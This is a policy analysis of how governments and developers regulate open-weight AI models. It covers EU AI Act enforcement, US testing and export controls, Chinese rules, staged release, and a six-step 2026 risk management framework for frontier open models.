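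Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information to providers, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads the requests as a sign that the cooperative period is over, though Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in Europe and gains business when they take enforcement seriously. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It may need them, because the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

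Withdrawal is a much weaker sanction for an open model, because the copies people have already downloaded remain even if the developer deletes its own upload and European companies stop offering the model.

### American policy from monitoring to exemption

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but it wanted officials to keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the evidence changed. President Biden had requested the advice in an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. AI Frontiers' later proposal to make openness the default is similar to the NTIA's advice.

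The Trump administration began its own testing programme in June 2026 with an executive order that let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, if the developers agreed. On 4 August officials showed technology companies a framework for these examinations. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it focused on the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open ones. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would need testing, though a breakthrough in open models might mean they need it later.

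Outsiders can't check these accounts against the framework's text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published it. Companies may also disagree with officials about which capabilities count as the most advanced.

A framework limited to the most advanced models would already leave out weaker ones, so a separate exemption for open models has an effect only when one catches up with the best closed models. Open models' lower capability is one possible reason for the exemption, but it doesn't make a separate exemption necessary. Testing would be most useful once an open model catches up, because nobody can recall it if a problem turns up after its release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that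 their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

### Proposals against Chinese models

The administration was less friendly to open models from China. In July 2026 some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The technology companies' letter, partly a response to these proposals, asked for a strong American "open ecosystem" instead of a ban (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

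These proposals don't fit neatly into any of the four views, because they depend on where a model comes from and how its developer made it. They could cover a harmless Chinese model but would not cover a dangerous American one. They might still punish distillation, if that is the aim, but they would do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can download the same weights from a site outside the United States.

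Brookings warned that a ban on American open models could also backfire. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, so many of them would build on Chinese models if American companies stopped releasing theirs.

### Where export controls still work

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). With a closed model, the government knows whom to restrict. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

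Nobody could cut off foreign access to Kimi K3, because anyone who has a copy can send it abroad. American export law generally excludes software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. A company could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

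American export controls apply to things that leave the United States or depend on American technology, but K3's weights originated in China. To keep Chinese models like K3 out of the country, the US government would need sanctions or a law aimed at the American companies that use or host them.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Control is most complete over unpublished weights. A government could require a licence before publication, but a Just Security article objects that developers would then have to check every recipient's identity, which would defeat the purpose of an open release. The article adds that such controls do little about misuse inside the United States.

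Chips are another chokepoint. Developers need large numbers of them for training, and users need at least 20 accelerators to run K3. A chip shortage can therefore delay the next model and make the current one more expensive to use, though it has almost no effect on a model that fits on a laptop.

Companies that host large models are the third chokepoint, because there are few enough of them for a government to find. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the US should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, and that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. But an American rule would bind only hosts that do business in America, and their law-abiding customers would lose access to the model along with those who misuse it.

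### China's rules for open and closed models

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with problems particular to advanced models, such as the need to test for unexpected behaviour.

TC260, a Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, wants stronger safety measures across the open source ecosystem, whereas the EU lightens the duties on smaller open models. Tse and colleagues report that the committee asks developers and open source communities to agree on common rules, state which uses they forbid, and warn people who download a model about its dangers and the security work they become responsible for.

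A licence that prohibited particular uses would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, though the EU might accept it if the prohibitions were narrow and served public safety. As with Meta's licence, anyone who had the weights could ignore the prohibitions.

### Options between full release and none

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing it immediately or keeping it closed permanently. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026 because it was worried about misuse. Approved security companies first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access and offered the model through a paid interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, as Tse and colleagues recount.

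Each stage of a staged release gives the developer a chance to stop. Security companies can also use the model during the early stages to find and fix software flaws before attackers get it. After the last stage, though, a staged release is no easier to reverse than any other, and attackers can find any flaws that remain unfixed.

A developer can also give the weights only to researchers it has vetted. The researchers can then run experiments that a paid interface wouldn't allow, and the developer knows who has a copy. But a single leak can make the weights available to anyone. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Letting researchers use the model on the developer's own machines is safer, but less convenient for them.

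After a developer publishes a model, other companies hold most of the remaining control over it. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove versions altered for criminal purposes, and services that run models can verify their customers and watch for abuse. Governments could require either by law. Tse and colleagues also see these companies as the main remaining point of control, but note that restrictions on a model's use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered copy. Hosts also can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Legal duties on hosts would therefore reduce misuse of a model the size of K3, which few criminals can run themselves, more than misuse of one that needs only a laptop.

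### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* arranges these measures in a sequence of six steps. It applies only to open models whose capabilities in dangerous fields approach or match the best available.

1. **Identify the risks.** Some involve criminals, but others are accidents. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it, and a flaw in a popular model can spread to every product built on it.
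2. **Set thresholds.** The developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would help them do, and how well society could cope. A published model reaches everyone from ordinary users to well-funded organisations at the same moment. The threshold for an open model should therefore be lower than for a closed one.
3. **Analyse the model.** The developer attacks its own model, by fine-tuning and other means, to find out the worst that somebody could do with it, and estimates the marginal risk of publishing it. It repeats the relevant tests after any major change to the model or the release plan. Models that surpass the best closed ones need the most testing, and those far behind need much less.
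4. **Decide on the release.** A model in the green zone is safe enough to publish even if somebody alters it. One in the yellow zone needs staged or restricted access. One in the red zone has to wait.
5. **Reduce the risks.** Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is among the most durable methods. Making a finished model forget dangerous material is less reliable, since researchers have reversed this by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A second model that screens requests can prevent accidents, but anyone with the weights can switch it off.
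6. **Assign responsibility.** The developer, the people who adapt the model, the hosts and the companies that build products on it each need their own safety procedures.

The framework takes its main idea from people who want to test what models can do, and its red zone from others who would keep the most dangerous models unpublished. It begins with the benefits of openness, which fits the interests of Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it.

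The framework's second step is probably its weakest. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four considerations, without a score or formula for combining them. They admit that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that wants to publish can therefore argue that a model belongs in the yellow zone when a more cautious developer would put it in the red zone. Under the framework, developers should also periodically review how small increases in risk add up over many releases, but no developer controls what the others publish.

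If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its release, the framework can only call on others, such as hosts and defenders, to respond. It also does not settle who is responsible for harm done with an altered model. Because the framework is voluntary, a laboratory that follows it and holds a model back may see a competitor publish an equally capable one after far less testing. Özcan and colleagues had already described this problem in 2025.
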